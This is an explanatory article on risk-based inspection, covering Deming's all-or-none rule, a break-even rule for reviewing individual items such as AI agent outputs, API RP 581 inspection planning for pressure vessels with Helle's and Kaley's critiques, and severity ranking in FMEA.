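# Risk-based inspection: matching the depth of review to the consequence of failure, in industry and for AI agent outputs

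## When to inspect everything, a sample or nothing

Risk-based inspection means checking items most closely where a missed defect would do the most harm, and checking the rest lightly or not at all. Plant engineers use it for pipework and pressure vessels, product designers for the ways a part can fail, and auditors for a company's accounts. Organisations that use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code or processing invoices, with little supervision) also have to decide how closely to check the agents' work.

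Inspection means examining an item for defects so that somebody can correct or reject it before it moves on. For documents and code it is usually called review, and the two words are interchangeable here. In the quality handbook of Western Electric, the American telephone-equipment maker, the inspector represents the user, who may be the final customer or the next department. Inspectors can examine every unit (full review), or examine a random sample and judge the rest by it (sampling).

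An escape is a defect that nobody catches. The catch rate is the share of defects that a reviewer finds and gets corrected. At a catch rate of 80%, one defect in five escapes even when every item is reviewed. The probability of failure is the chance that an item is defective or will fail in a stated period. The consequence of failure is the loss if the defect gets through, whether in money, injury or other harm. Risk is the probability of failure multiplied by its consequence. For example, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 50% chance of losing $200 both carry a risk of $100, although the second loss is fifty times as likely.

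### Deming's all-or-none rule

A factory that buys parts can decide whether to inspect them by comparing their defect rate with the ratio of two costs. W. Edwards Deming's *Out of the Crisis* (1986) gives the rule, and SPC for Excel's newsletter *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) restates it. Let p be the average share of incoming parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of letting a defective part through, which covers dismantling, repairing, reassembling and retesting the finished product. The factory spends least by inspecting nothing if p is below k1/k2, the break-even defect rate, and by inspecting every part if p is above it.

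To see why no middle course wins, suppose the factory inspects a randomly chosen fraction f of the parts. The average cost per part is then

f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2.

The price of a replacement part doesn't affect the choice, because the factory has to replace a bad part wherever it finds it. The remaining cost is linear in f, since each additional part inspected adds the same k1 and subtracts the same p × k2. Inspecting every part is therefore cheapest when p × k2 is greater than k1, and inspecting none is cheapest when it is less.

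Deming's television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, although only 0.015% were bad. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, about 67 times the actual rate. The company spent 30 cents per circuit to avoid an expected repair bill of less than half a cent, and with 60 circuits in a set, it wasted nearly $18 per television. A department store in the same book did best to check every transaction. Checking one cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, which is twice that rate.

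A classroom exercise from SPC for Excel illustrates the rule with fifteen playing cards, where clubs count as defective, so p is 25%. If inspection costs $1 a card and a missed club costs $10, full inspection costs about $20 on average, counting the inspection of replacements, and no inspection costs about $42. If inspection costs $2 and a missed club $5, no inspection is cheaper, at about $29 compared with $40 for full inspection.

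The rule assumes that the factory considers one kind of part at a time, tests every finished product before shipping, and has spare parts to replace bad ones. It also assumes that a bad part always makes the product fail the final test and a good part never does. The test therefore catches every escape inside the factory, and an accountant can look up the cost of the repair. When defects can reach the market, k2 is much harder to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (PPM stands for parts per million), accepts Deming's logic but points out that damage to the company's reputation accounts for most of the cost of a bad part and is hard to quantify.

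Deming had made much the same objection years before his book, in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), where he wrote that no dollar value can be put on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost through it. He also guessed that Japanese manufacturers would have turned down statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on a cost-benefit analysis. The rule is therefore safest where p and k1/k2 are far apart. In the television case, the answer would have been the same even if the estimate of k2 had been one-sixtieth of the true value. In the department store, the answer would have been reversed if the estimate had been more than double the true value.

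SPC for Excel cautions that the incoming parts must be in statistical control, which is in effect a fifth assumption. Their defect rate must vary only at random around a steady level. As Deming explained, a manufacturer can rationally predict tomorrow's quality from today's only if its process is in control. The rule depends on such a prediction because p has to describe parts that nobody has looked at yet. Deming thought that a factory reaches control only when people find and remove the causes of trouble one by one. So a company that chooses "no inspection" still has to examine enough parts to know that the supplier's process has not shifted. He described a firm that got rid of eight of its ten inspectors and recorded fewer defects, until the bad items came back with claims.

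### When a sample does better

The all-or-none result applies well beyond Deming's bin of parts. It holds whenever the quality of each item is independent of the others, all items share one known defect rate, and the total cost is the sum of the costs for each item. It still holds if inspectors make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent too. Sampling can be the cheapest policy only when one of these conditions fails.

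Defects are not independent when items come in batches that share a cause. A worn tool affects a whole run, so one bad part is evidence that others in the run are bad. Suppose, for illustration, that lots hold 1,000 parts, inspecting a part costs $1, and a bad part that gets through costs $50, so inspection breaks even at a 2% defect rate. Nine lots in ten are clean and the tenth is 10% defective, which makes the average rate 1%. Because that is below break-even, the all-or-none rule favours no inspection, at an expected $500 a lot, over full inspection at $1,000. Now suppose the factory inspects 50 parts from each lot, and the other 950 only if one of the 50 is bad. A clean lot then costs $50. The sample exposes a bad lot more than 99% of the time, and a bad lot costs about $1,018 on average. Across all lots, the average cost is about $147 a lot.

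That saving comes entirely from variation in the defect rate between lots. If every lot were 1% defective, the same plan would cost about $730 a lot, more than no inspection, because the factory would learn nothing new from the sample and would often carry out a full inspection that wasn't worth the cost.

A buyer may also not know p at all. For a supplier with a short record, Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that the next trial will succeed, assuming that every success rate was equally likely at the start. After c clean lots out of L, the chance that the next lot is clean is (c + 1)/(L + 2). This is one half before the first delivery, two-thirds after one clean lot and 99.9% after a thousand. Early inspections have value beyond the defects they find, because they help show whether the supplier's p is above or below k1/k2. A random sample is the cheap way to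 find this out. Baudin describes a more cautious practice, in which the buyer inspects everything from a new or distrusted supplier until the record improves, and then stops.

The total cost may also differ from the sum of the costs for each item. The clearest example is a test that destroys the part, as with fuses, where inspecting every one would leave none to sell.

Sampling is of little use for very rare defects. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has sent three bad parts in the last million and delivers 1,000 a day. A lot accepted without inspection has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Raising that to 99.7% takes a sample of 260 parts, and raising it to 99.9% takes 760, about three-quarters of every delivery. The larger sample lengthens the average gap between bad lots from 249 days to 999. Baudin would rather build simple pass-or-fail gauges into the production process,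 where they check every part. A single bad part from such a supplier is strong evidence that something has changed, so he would then inspect everything until the supplier had solved the problem.

Deming complained that acceptance sampling, which passes or rejects a lot based on a sample, cannot put quality into a lot that lacks it. Baudin also warns that a plan with an "acceptable quality limit" of 1% may pass half of the lots that are 10% defective, though buyers often read that limit as the maximum share of defects they will receive.

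### The break-even rule

Deming's rule assumes that every part in a bin has the same p and k2, and that the inspector misses nothing. In practice, p and k2 vary from one invoice, code change or length of pipe to the next, and reviewers miss things. A rule applied to each item separately can account for both.

Let p be the probability that the item is defective, d the catch rate, L the loss if the defect gets through, and c the cost of the review. Without review the expected loss is p × L. With review the organisation pays c for certain, and it still suffers the loss if the item is defective and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). Review is the cheaper course when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL. Cancelling the common terms leaves

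p × d × L > c.

This is Deming's threshold when the catch rate is perfect, with L and c in place of his k2 and k1. A lower catch rate d raises the defect rate at which review becomes worthwhile from c/L to c/(dL). In the department store, a checker who caught only half of the mistakes would prevent 25 cents of loss per transaction at a cost of 25 cents, so checking everything would no longer save money.

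Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, arrives at an equivalent condition for software that reads amounts, dates and account numbers off invoices and bank statements. Lonkar starts from q, the probability that a field is correct, and r_H, the probability that a field is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting the field unseen costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + r_H × L, so review is better exactly when

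q < 1 − r_H − c/L.

If review adds no new errors, a field is wrong afterwards only if it was wrong before and the reviewer missed the error, so r_H = p(1 − d). Substituting this and q = 1 − p into the condition gives 1 − p < 1 − p + pd − c/L, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

Reviewers sometimes add errors, and Lonkar wants organisations to count the correct outputs that a reviewer changed needlessly. Suppose a reviewer spoils a share a of the correct items, and a spoiled item costs as much as any other bad one. The benefit of review then falls from pdL to [pd − (1 − p)a]L. With illustrative values of 2% for p and 80% for d, a spoiling rate of 1% removes about 60% of the benefit, and at about 1.6% review does as much harm as good even if it costs nothing. This matters most where defects are rare, because review cannot improve a correct item and nearly all the items are correct.

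Lonkar's result is mathematical, with no trial to support it, and an organisation still has to estimate L, c and r_H for itself. But it does show the flaw in the common practice of setting a single confidence cut-off and sending everything below it to a person. If a payment amount and a line of description each have a 98% chance of being right, the payment amount may be well worth checking and the description not.

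### A worked example with 1,000 items

The figures in this example are illustrative. A batch holds 1,000 items, each with a 2% chance of being defective. Reviewing an item costs $5, and reviews catch 80% of defects. A missed defect would cost $10 in each of 900 items, $500 in each of 90, and $50,000 in each of the remaining 10.

A review prevents, on average, 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of the potential loss from an item. That is 16 cents for a $10 item, $8 for a $500 item and $800 for a $50,000 item. A $5 review breaks even at a potential loss of $312.50, so the rule is to review the 100 items above that amount and skip the other 900.

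| Policy (illustrative figures) | Items reviewed | Cost of review | Expected loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | $5,000 | $8,864 | $3,864 |
| Uniform random sample of 10% | 100 | $500 | about $886 | about $386 |
| Review of the 100 costlier items | 100 | $500 | $8,720 | $8,220 |

Full review pays for itself overall, but $4,500 of the $5,000 goes on the 900 cheap items, where it averts only $144 in losses. The random sample costs the same as the selective policy but averts about a tenth as much, because on average it includes only one of the ten $50,000 items. However, the sample provides an estimate of the defect rate across the whole batch, which can't be obtained by reviewing only the costly items.

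With no review, the batch would lose $11,080 on average. The selective policy cuts that to $2,360, of which $180 comes from the 900 unreviewed items and $2,180 from defects the reviewers missed. Further effort should therefore go to items already reviewed. A second reviewer who caught 80% of what the first one missed would avert another $160 in losses on each $50,000 item, at a cost of $5. On each $500 item, the same review would avert $1.60, which is less than it costs.

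These figures are averages over many batches, and single batches will look quite different. In about four batches out of five, none of the ten most costly items is defective, so reviewing them finds nothing, even though those reviews account for $8,000 of the benefit. Someone who judged reviews by what they usually find would cut these first.

These calculations assume a known defect rate, known losses and a correct ranking of the items. An error in the defect rate matters little for the $50,000 items, which are worth reviewing at any rate above 0.0125%, or for the $10 items, which are worth reviewing only above 62.5%. The $500 items are worth reviewing only above 1.25%, so reviewing them would lose money if the true rate were 1% rather than 2%, and it takes a sizeable sample to tell those two rates apart. A mistake in the ranking can cost far more. Misfiling one $50,000 item among the $10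 items forgoes an expected $800 of averted loss, over five times what reviewing all 900 of the $10 items would have averted. Because nobody reviews the $10 items, the mistake stays hidden until the loss occurs.

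## Inspecting process plants by probability and consequence of failure

Refineries and chemical plants keep flammable and toxic fluids under pressure in steel vessels and pipes, which slowly corrode. An inspector usually can't examine the inside of a vessel until operators shut it down and empty it, so the owner has to choose inspection dates years ahead. A corroding vessel becomes more likely to fail every year, whereas the break-even rule uses a fixed probability of failure. The owner therefore has to decide when the probability has risen too far.

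### From fixed intervals to RP 580 and RP 581

Owners used to set inspection dates by the calendar or by the measured condition of the steel. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, first published API 510, its code for inspecting pressure vessels, in 1958. According to the foreword, API wanted to preserve a trend toward uniform maintenance and inspection. *Asset Intelligence Report*, by the engineering firm E2G, gives an internal inspection every ten years as an example of a traditional requirement. *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (Kaley, 2025) states that the only strategy for prioritising inspections in 1993 was to base the intervals on condition, which stood in for the probability of failure. Neither approach accounted for the consequences of a leak, so two vessels that corroded at the same rate were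 due for inspection on the same date, even if one held water and the other propane.

By 1993, several serious accidents had led the US workplace regulator, OSHA, to issue rules on process safety. That year, API started a joint project with oil and chemical companies, including BP, Shell, Dow Chemical and Saudi Aramco, to make inspection planning account for the consequences of failure. The companies reviewed and extended a method that the risk-management firm DNV had developed. They wanted a method that inspectors and plant engineers could use without expertise in probability, and they thought the computers of the time ruled out a fully quantitative one. According to DNV, the method was originally meant to be a workbook for easy hand calculations, so the main results came in look-up tables.

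The project led to two documents that API calls recommended practices (RPs). RP 580, published in 2002, sets out the principles and minimum requirements of a risk-based inspection programme. RP 581 contains the calculations. It began as the project's own report, which API released in 1996, and became RP 581 with the second edition in 2008. The current RP 580 dates from 2023, with an addendum from 2025. The current RP 581 is the 692-page fourth edition, API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2025). API now describes the procedures in RP 581 as "semiquantitative", but in the third edition, *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016), it described them as "quantitative".

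### The procedure

An owner starts by listing the plant's pressurised equipment, with each item's materials, dimensions, contents, operating conditions and inspection history. Engineers then identify how each item could deteriorate. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology* (2024), a handbook for inspection software, lists eight groups of damage mechanisms from RP 581, including thinning, stress corrosion cracking, fatigue and brittle fracture.

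The engineers next estimate each item's probability of failure and its consequence, and multiply the two to get its risk. Failure here means only that the fluid escapes, whether through a small leak or a rupture. The engineers can rank the items on a five-by-five matrix, with probability categories from 1 to 5 and consequence categories from A to E. They plan inspections for the items whose risk is too high, and repeat the assessment when the results come in. Gul (2025), in *Statistical Risk-Based Inspection*, warns that this process takes a lot of data and expertise in several disciplines.

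Owners can save effort this way if a few items carry most of the risk. Kaley (2009), in *API RP 581 Risk-based Inspection Technology*, attributes 80% to 90% of a typical process unit's risk to 10% to 20% of its equipment. API makes the same point without the percentages. These percentages are shares of calculated risk, and actual leaks may be more evenly spread. RP 581 multiplies several factors that can each vary a hundredfold or more, and any such calculation tends to concentrate the total in a few items.

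### How the probability of failure rises and falls

RP 581 calculates the yearly probability of failure of a vessel or pipe as

generic failure frequency × damage factor × management systems factor.

The generic failure frequency is an average for the type of equipment, taken from refining and petrochemical industry failure records. It is 0.0000306 a year for heat exchangers and pipes, or about one failure in 33,000 years of service. The frequency for the bottoms of storage tanks is more than twenty times as high, at 0.00072 a year.

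The management systems factor adjusts for how well the site is run. Assessors score the site with a questionnaire, and Cenosco converts a score of s per cent into a factor of 10^(1 − 0.02s). A score of zero gives a factor of 10, 50% gives 1, and 100% gives 0.1. Every item on the site gets the same factor, so it moves every inspection date without changing the ranking.

The damage factor expresses how much more likely a particular item is to fail than the generic frequency implies, given the damage it may have suffered and what inspectors have learned about it. Kaley (2014), in *API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Methodology*, works through the calculation for a cylindrical vessel 60 inches across, with a wall 0.5 inches thick and a design pressure of 187.5 pounds per square inch. Engineers expect the wall to lose 0.005 inches a year. The design requires at least 0.375 inches of steel, so at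 that rate the spare metal runs out after 25 years.

If the estimated rate comes from a weak source, such as published tables or expert opinion, RP 581 assigns a 50% chance that it is right, a 30% chance that the true rate is twice as high, and a 20% chance that the true rate is four times as high. After 25 years, the vessel would have lost a quarter of its wall thickness at the estimated rate, half at twice that rate, and all of it at four times that rate.

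For each case, a structural formula compares the strength of the remaining wall with the stress from the pressure. Let A be the expected fraction of the wall lost (here 0.25), k the multiple of the expected rate (1, 2 or 4), and S the stress in the original wall as a fraction of the stress at which the steel gives way (here 0.215). The safety margin, measured in standard deviations, is then

β = (1 − kA − S) / √[(0.2kA)² + (0.2(1 − kA))² + (0.05S)²].

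The numerator is the strength left over after thinning and pressure. The denominator combines Kaley's values for the uncertainties in the thinning (20%), the strength of the steel (20%) and the pressure (5%). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the margins give failure probabilities of about 0.04% at the expected thinning rate, 2.2% at twice that rate and 86% at four times.

Weighting these by 50%, 30% and 20% gives an overall structural probability of 17.9%. Kaley divides this by a fixed adjustment factor of 0.000156 to get a damage factor of 1,145. Multiplying that by the generic frequency of 0.0000306 and a management factor of 1 gives a failure probability of 3.5% a year. This is about a fifth of the structural probability because the generic frequency is about a fifth of the adjustment factor.

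Without inspections, Kaley's formula gives the same vessel a damage factor of about 6 after ten years, 131 after fifteen and 697 after twenty. The steep rise comes from the possibility of fourfold corrosion, which accounts for 96% of the total by year 25.

Suppose inspectors now examine the vessel and find the amount of thinning the engineers expected. RP 581 grades inspections from A (highly effective) to E (ineffective). In the second edition, an external inspection for general thinning gets an A if ultrasonic scanning covers 50% to 100% of the surface. For an internal inspection, ReliaWiki's *Probability of Failure* lists the grade A standard as examining 50% to 100% of the surface and taking thickness measurements.

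For a grade A inspection, RP 581 puts the chance of such a reassuring result at 90% if the expected corrosion rate is correct, 9% if the true rate is twice that, and 1% if it is four times that. Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.45, 0.027 and 0.002, and rescales the results to add up to one. The chance that corrosion is at the expected rate rises from 50% to 94%, and the chance that it is at four times that rate falls from 20% to 0.4%. The damage factor drops to 33, and the failure probability drops to 0.10% a year.

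Inspecting a vessel does not change the thickness of its steel. According to API, inspection does not itself reduce risk, but it does reduce uncertainty about the damage. If an inspection finds that a vessel is corroding four times too fast, the calculated risk rises, and the vessel becomes safer only when somebody repairs or replaces it.

The example also leaves out whether the vessel has survived so far, which the operator already knows. A vessel corroding at four times the expected rate would have had an 86% chance of failing within 25 years, so one that is still holding pressure at that age has probably not been corroding that fast. Applying Bayes' theorem to its survival alone would cut the chance of fourfold corrosion from 20% to about 3%. The figure of 3.5% is therefore probably too high for a vessel that has lasted that long, at least under the method's own model.

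### Consequence and the risk target

RP 581 expresses the consequence of failure either as the area a release would affect or as a financial loss. The calculation covers four hole sizes, from a small leak to a rupture. In the simpler of its two versions, the engineer picks the reference fluid closest to the vessel's contents in boiling point and molecular weight. The engineer then estimates how fast the fluid would escape, how much is available to escape, and whether it would come out all at once or continuously. Equipment that detects leaks and isolates the vessel reduces the estimated consequence.

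The engineer uses these figures to calculate the area in which a release would damage equipment or injure people. The financial version adds up the cost of damaged equipment, lost production, injuries and deaths, and environmental harm. Both measures are in real units, unlike the severity scores in failure mode and effects analysis, so a consequence of $5 million is ten times as bad as one of $500,000.

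As Kaley (2009) explains in the last part of the same series, RP 581 treats consequence as constant over time, so the growth in risk comes from the damage factor. The owner can project this growth, and the next inspection is due when the projected risk crosses a target, which API leaves the owner to set. The software described in Cenosco's *RBI 581 Overview* increases the item's age step by step until its risk exceeds the target, and reports the result as the maximum inspection interval. An owner can set separate targets for area and money, and can also enter the interval that local law requires.

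The software described in GE Digital's *RBI Analyses* calculates the risk on a planning date with and without an inspection, and recommends an inspection of grade A, B or C if one would help. It also accepts a maximum damage factor, which limits how far an item is allowed to deteriorate.

Unlike the break-even rule, the target leaves out the cost of inspecting. Owners who use it can pay for an inspection that costs more than the loss it prevents, or skip a cheap one that would be worth the money. But a target is easier to apply, and it lets an owner limit the danger to workers and neighbours without first pricing every inspection.

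### One vessel with three consequences

Kaley's 2014 example stops at the probability of failure, so the consequences and risk target below are illustrative. Suppose the vessel's owner accepts a risk of up to $10,000 a year, and a failure would cost $5 million, $500,000 or $100,000, depending on what the vessel holds and what is next to it. The corrosion and the steel are the same in each case.

If a failure would cost $5 million, the target allows a failure probability of 0.2% a year. By Kaley's formula, an uninspected vessel passes that level during its 14th year. At $500,000, the limit is 2%, and the vessel reaches it during its 20th year. At $100,000, the limit is 10%, and the vessel is still below it after 40 years, when the risk is about $7,100 a year.

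The consequence also affects how thorough the inspection has to be. The table applies Kaley's formula to the vessel at year 25, assuming its only inspection so far confirmed the expected corrosion rate. The grade descriptions are the second edition's examples of external inspections for general thinning.

| Grade of inspection | What inspectors do | Damage factor at year 25 | Failure probability per year | Risk per year if failure costs $5 million (illustrative) | If $500,000 (illustrative) | If $100,000 (illustrative) |
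|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Nothing, or a few thickness readings with poor records | 1,145 | 3.5% | $175,200 | $17,500 | $3,500 |
| D | A few thickness readings with a documented plan | 884 | 2.7% | $135,200 | $13,500 | $2,700 |
| C | Spot readings, covering 2% to 3% | 615 | 1.9% | $94,100 | $9,400 | $1,900 |
| B | Ultrasonic scanning of about 20% | 278 | 0.85% | $42,500 | $4,250 | $850 |
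| A | Ultrasonic scanning of 50% to 100% | 33 | 0.10% | $5,100 | $510 | $100 |

If a failure would cost $5 million, only a grade A inspection keeps the risk below $10,000 a year until year 25. After that inspection, the risk stays under the target until the vessel's 30th year. If a failure would cost $500,000, spot readings are just enough. If it would cost $100,000, the vessel needs no inspection under this target.

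By year 40, the wall of the vessel whose failure would cost $100,000 would probably be down to 0.3 inches, below the design minimum of 0.375. Kaley says the developers intended this, so that owners could keep equipment of very low consequence in service below its design thickness and, in some cases, run it until it fails. This approach depends on an accurate consequence estimate. If someone enters $100,000 for a vessel whose failure would cost $5 million, nobody will inspect it for 40 years, and by year 25 its true risk will be more than seventeen times the target.

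### Helle's objections to the method

The corrosion specialist Henk Helle thinks the calculation has no sound basis. In *Five fatal flaws in API RP 581* (Helle, 2012), he criticises the second edition's generic failure frequencies, damage factors, statistical predictions and heavy reliance on inspection. He blames these for ineffective and inefficient inspection programmes.

A generic failure frequency describes a population of vessels rather than the lifespan of one, so it can be estimated by observing many vessels for a short time. Ten thousand vessels observed for ten years provide 100,000 years of service, in which a rate of 0.0000306 per year would produce about three failures. An estimate from three failures is very rough, but it requires no extrapolation. This weakens Helle's argument that nobody can know the generic frequencies. He reasons that they imply lifetimes of roughly 1,000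 to 30,000 years, while useful records cover at most 10 or 20 years, so the figures must be wild extrapolations.

He has a better argument about how RP 581 uses these averages. API describes the generic frequency as the failure rate before any specific damage from the operating environment, but Helle assumes that it comes from ordinary failure records, which would include equipment that had corroded or cracked. In the second edition, the damage factor could never fall below 1. On a site with an average management score, every item was therefore rated at least as likely to fail as the average item in the records, and most damaged items were rated more likely to, so the predicted total had to exceed the industry's experience. Kaley's 2014 revision partly addresses this by letting the damage factor fall to 0.1.

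Helle also objects that RP 581 raises an item's calculated risk whenever engineers recognise a threat to it. He argues that recognising a threat lowers the real probability of failure, because designers choose materials to withstand the threats they know about. He says failures usually come from several factors acting together, at least one of them new or unrecognised. This seems right as a warning, since a damage factor can only cover a mechanism that somebody has identified. Undetected damage also preceded accidents at refineries owned by Tesoro and Chevron, which a later section describes. But known threats still matter. Designers expected Kaley's vessel to corrode and gave it spare metal to allow for this, and its safety still depends on whether they estimated the corrosion rate correctly.

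The vessel does support Helle's complaint in another way. The calculation looks precise, but nearly all of the vessel's uninspected risk comes from the 20% chance of fourfold corrosion. That 20% is a default allowance for surprises when data are poor, and is not based on measurements of this vessel or others like it.

Some of his criticism concerns the Weibull distribution, a statistical curve that RP 581 uses to predict failures of relief valves and heat-exchanger tube bundles. Helle claims that a Weibull curve will fit any three successive data points perfectly. He overstates this, since a curve with two parameters can generally be fitted exactly to two points but not three. More broadly, he reasonably argues that a curve fitted to a handful of failures is little help in predicting the next one, particularly if the failures had different causes.

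Helle points out that design corrosion rates are typically below 0.1 mm a year, while an ultrasonic reading in the field can be wrong by 0.5 mm in either direction. A vessel losing 0.1 mm a year takes five years to lose as much metal as the error in a single reading. Inspectors therefore need four or five readings, at least a year apart, to confirm that a vessel is hardly corroding. He calls this pointless where engineers already know that the process can't cause corrosion.

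Helle lists six forms of cracking that the industry discovered between 1950 and 1990, such as the cracking of carbon steel in fuel-grade ethanol. Inspectors would have had little chance of finding any of them from outside while the plant was running. He recommends that engineers predict where and how each item could deteriorate, keep the process within safe limits, and use inspections to check those predictions. He also notes that RP 581 calls for a corrosion engineer or similar specialist to choose the inspection areas for localised thinning but not for general thinning, although general thinning also varies predictably across a vessel.

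Much of this is compatible with risk-based inspection, which also asks engineers to identify damage mechanisms before anyone plans an inspection. Helle objects mainly to the numbers that come afterwards. But his paper contains no leak rates or inspection costs from plants that followed RP 581, so his claim that the method has produced bad programmes rests on engineering argument alone.

### Kaley's defence and her proposal to retire RP 581

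Kaley conceded several technical faults in a 2014 paper. The look-up table in the second edition came from a single reference vessel whose spare metal made up a quarter of its wall, but users applied the table to all kinds of equipment. The calculation also counted uncertainty about corrosion twice, once through the three possible rates and again through a margin for error in the thickness.

The reference vessel matters most for thin equipment. Kaley's example is a vessel with a 0.188-inch wall and no spare metal, after nine years of service and three grade B inspections. The old table gives it a damage factor of no more than 15, while a calculation with the vessel's own dimensions gives 56.5. Relying on the table would have underestimated the vessel's probability of failure by a factor of nearly four.

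In the same paper she argues that such errors usually matter little in practice, because owners use the method to rank equipment and do not need exact probabilities. That is a fair defence of the ranking, since the order of the items would stay the same if every generic frequency were ten times too high. But the inspection dates would change, because they depend on when a risk in dollars or square feet crosses a fixed target. The illustrative $500,000 vessel reaches its target in year 20, but with a generic frequency one-tenth as high it would never reach it, even with its wall corroded through. An owner could compensate by lowering the target, but would have to know that the frequencies were wrong.

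Plants can't easily tell from their own records whether their true failure rate is higher than the generic rate. At the generic rate, a site with 1,000 undamaged vessels would average one failure about every 33 years. Even if the true rate were three times as high, the site could easily go a decade without a failure.

In her 2025 article, Kaley recommends that API retire RP 581, for reasons that differ from Helle's. She considers the method a success, but thinks that the computing limits of the early 1990s no longer apply and that the committee should use the data and artificial intelligence now available to work on a fully quantitative replacement. Her article appeared about six months after the fourth edition, which API still lists as current.

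She credits risk-based inspection with improving reliability and greatly reducing leaks from fixed equipment over thirty years. She says it has also often cut costs, because owners dropped unnecessary inspections and replaced expensive internal inspections with external ones. *The RBI Process*, from Inspectioneering, the trade journal that published her article, notes that cost reduction is not a direct objective of an assessment, though it may follow from a better understanding of the risks.

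The evidence for these benefits is weak. Kaley's history of the project gives no leak counts or costs to support them and does not compare plants that adopted the method with plants that kept fixed intervals. She accepts that unexpected leaks continue. Even a clear fall in leaks since 1993 would be hard to attribute to RP 581, because the OSHA rules she mentions pushed the whole industry to improve its safety management in the same period. Kaley also has a stake in the verdict, because she is an API committee member who took part in the work. That gives her an unusually good view of what happened, and her willingness to retire the method counts in her favour, but an independent study with figures would be stronger evidence.

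A more direct test of the method would be to have several teams assess the same plant separately and compare their results. If competent teams disagree about which items are dangerous, the ranking depends heavily on who does the work. Kaley's formula gives an idea of how far apart their results could be, even for a single vessel.

Suppose one team considers the source of the corrosion rate poor and another considers it very good. With no inspections, the first team gets the damage factor of 1,145 at year 25, and the second gets 299. A disagreement about the rate itself has a much larger effect. If both teams consider the source poor, but the second expects the wall to lose 0.0025 inches a year instead of 0.005, the second team's damage factor is only about 30. For the illustrative vessel whose failure would cost $5 million, the team with the higher rate would schedule the first inspection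 in year 14, and the team with the lower rate in year 28.

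## Ranking failure modes by severity in FMEA

Engineers apply RP 581 to existing equipment, which usually has an inspection history, but a team designing a new car part or production line has to imagine how it could go wrong. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a structured way to do this. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates FMEA to 1949, when it first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals also use it. An analysis can list hundreds of possible failures, so the team needs a way to decide which to address first.

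### From function to action

The team starts with a function, which is what a part or process step has to do. It then asks how the function could fail (the failure mode), what would happen if it did (the effect) and why it would fail (the cause).

For example, a car factory might use a bolt to hold a steering joint together and a clip to hold door trim in place. One failure mode is a loose bolt. Its effect is that the joint separates and the driver loses control, and its cause is a wrong setting on the tightening tool. Another failure mode is a clip that isn't fully pushed in. Its effect is a rattle, and its cause is a worn fitting tool.

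Next, the team records the factory's existing controls. Prevention controls, such as written instructions for setting up the tool, make the cause less likely. Detection controls find the cause or the failure before the part moves on. Barsalou's examples include inspecting every part, random sampling and devices that physically stop a bad part from reaching the next step.

The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A severity of 10 means the failure could endanger someone without warning. On the scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a severity of 4 to 6 means the customer is uncomfortable or annoyed, and 1 means the customer will probably not notice. The occurrence rating rises with the frequency of the cause, and the detection rating rises as the chance of catching the problem falls. Suppose the team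 gives the steering bolt 10, 4 and 2, and the trim clip 4, 4 and 5. The bolt's detection rating is low because the factory checks the tightness of every bolt.

Finally, the team chooses actions, gives each one an owner and a due date, and re-rates the failure once the actions are complete. The severity rating rarely changes. Better instructions or closer inspection can make a loose steering bolt less common or easier to find, but only a different design can make it less dangerous.

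Barsalou notes that FMEA overlooks failures that need several events to coincide. Helle made a similar complaint about RP 581. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A, partly deals with this. If a failure would go unnoticed, analysts must also consider what would happen if a second failure followed.

### The criticality number

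MIL-STD-1629A has four severity categories. A Category I failure may kill someone or destroy the aircraft, tank or ship. Category II covers severe injury or major damage that ends the mission, and Category III covers minor injury or damage that delays or degrades it. A Category IV failure leads only to an unscheduled repair.

Within a category, analysts can calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

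C = β × α × λ × t.

Here β is the failure effect probability, the chance that the failure mode leads to the loss in question. The mode ratio α is the share of the part's failures that occur in this mode, λ is the part's failure rate, and t is its operating time.

In the standard's worked example, a part fails 7.2 times per million hours. One Category II failure mode accounts for 30% of the failures and another for 20%. With β at 0.5 and a mission phase of one hour, the criticality numbers are 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 = 1.08 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 = 0.72, for a total of 1.80. The part should therefore cause 1.8 Category II losses per million such missions.

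The other 50% of the failures are in Category IV. If β is 0.5 for them too, their criticality number is also 1.80, although they lead only to repairs, so DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report* cautions against comparing the numbers across severity classes. The Department of Defense has analysts plot the failures on a matrix, with severity along one side and likelihood along the other.

Each term in the formula is a real probability, rate or time, so it makes sense to multiply them. An analyst can then multiply the result by the dollar loss from the outcome to get an expected loss, as in the break-even rule. The inputs can still be poor. β is the analyst's own judgement, and the standard's band for a "probable" loss runs from 0.1 to 1, so two analysts who both call a loss "probable" could choose values that differ almost tenfold. The Department of Defense advises using criticality numbers only as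 indicators of relative priority.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

Car makers have traditionally used a simpler figure that needs no failure rates. The risk priority number (RPN) is

severity × occurrence × detection,

which can be anything from 1 to 1,000. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, describes how companies calculate it for several problems and then work on the one with the highest number.

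The steering bolt scores 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, and the trim clip scores 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. A company that ranked faults by RPN would give a rattle the same priority as a fault that can kill the driver.

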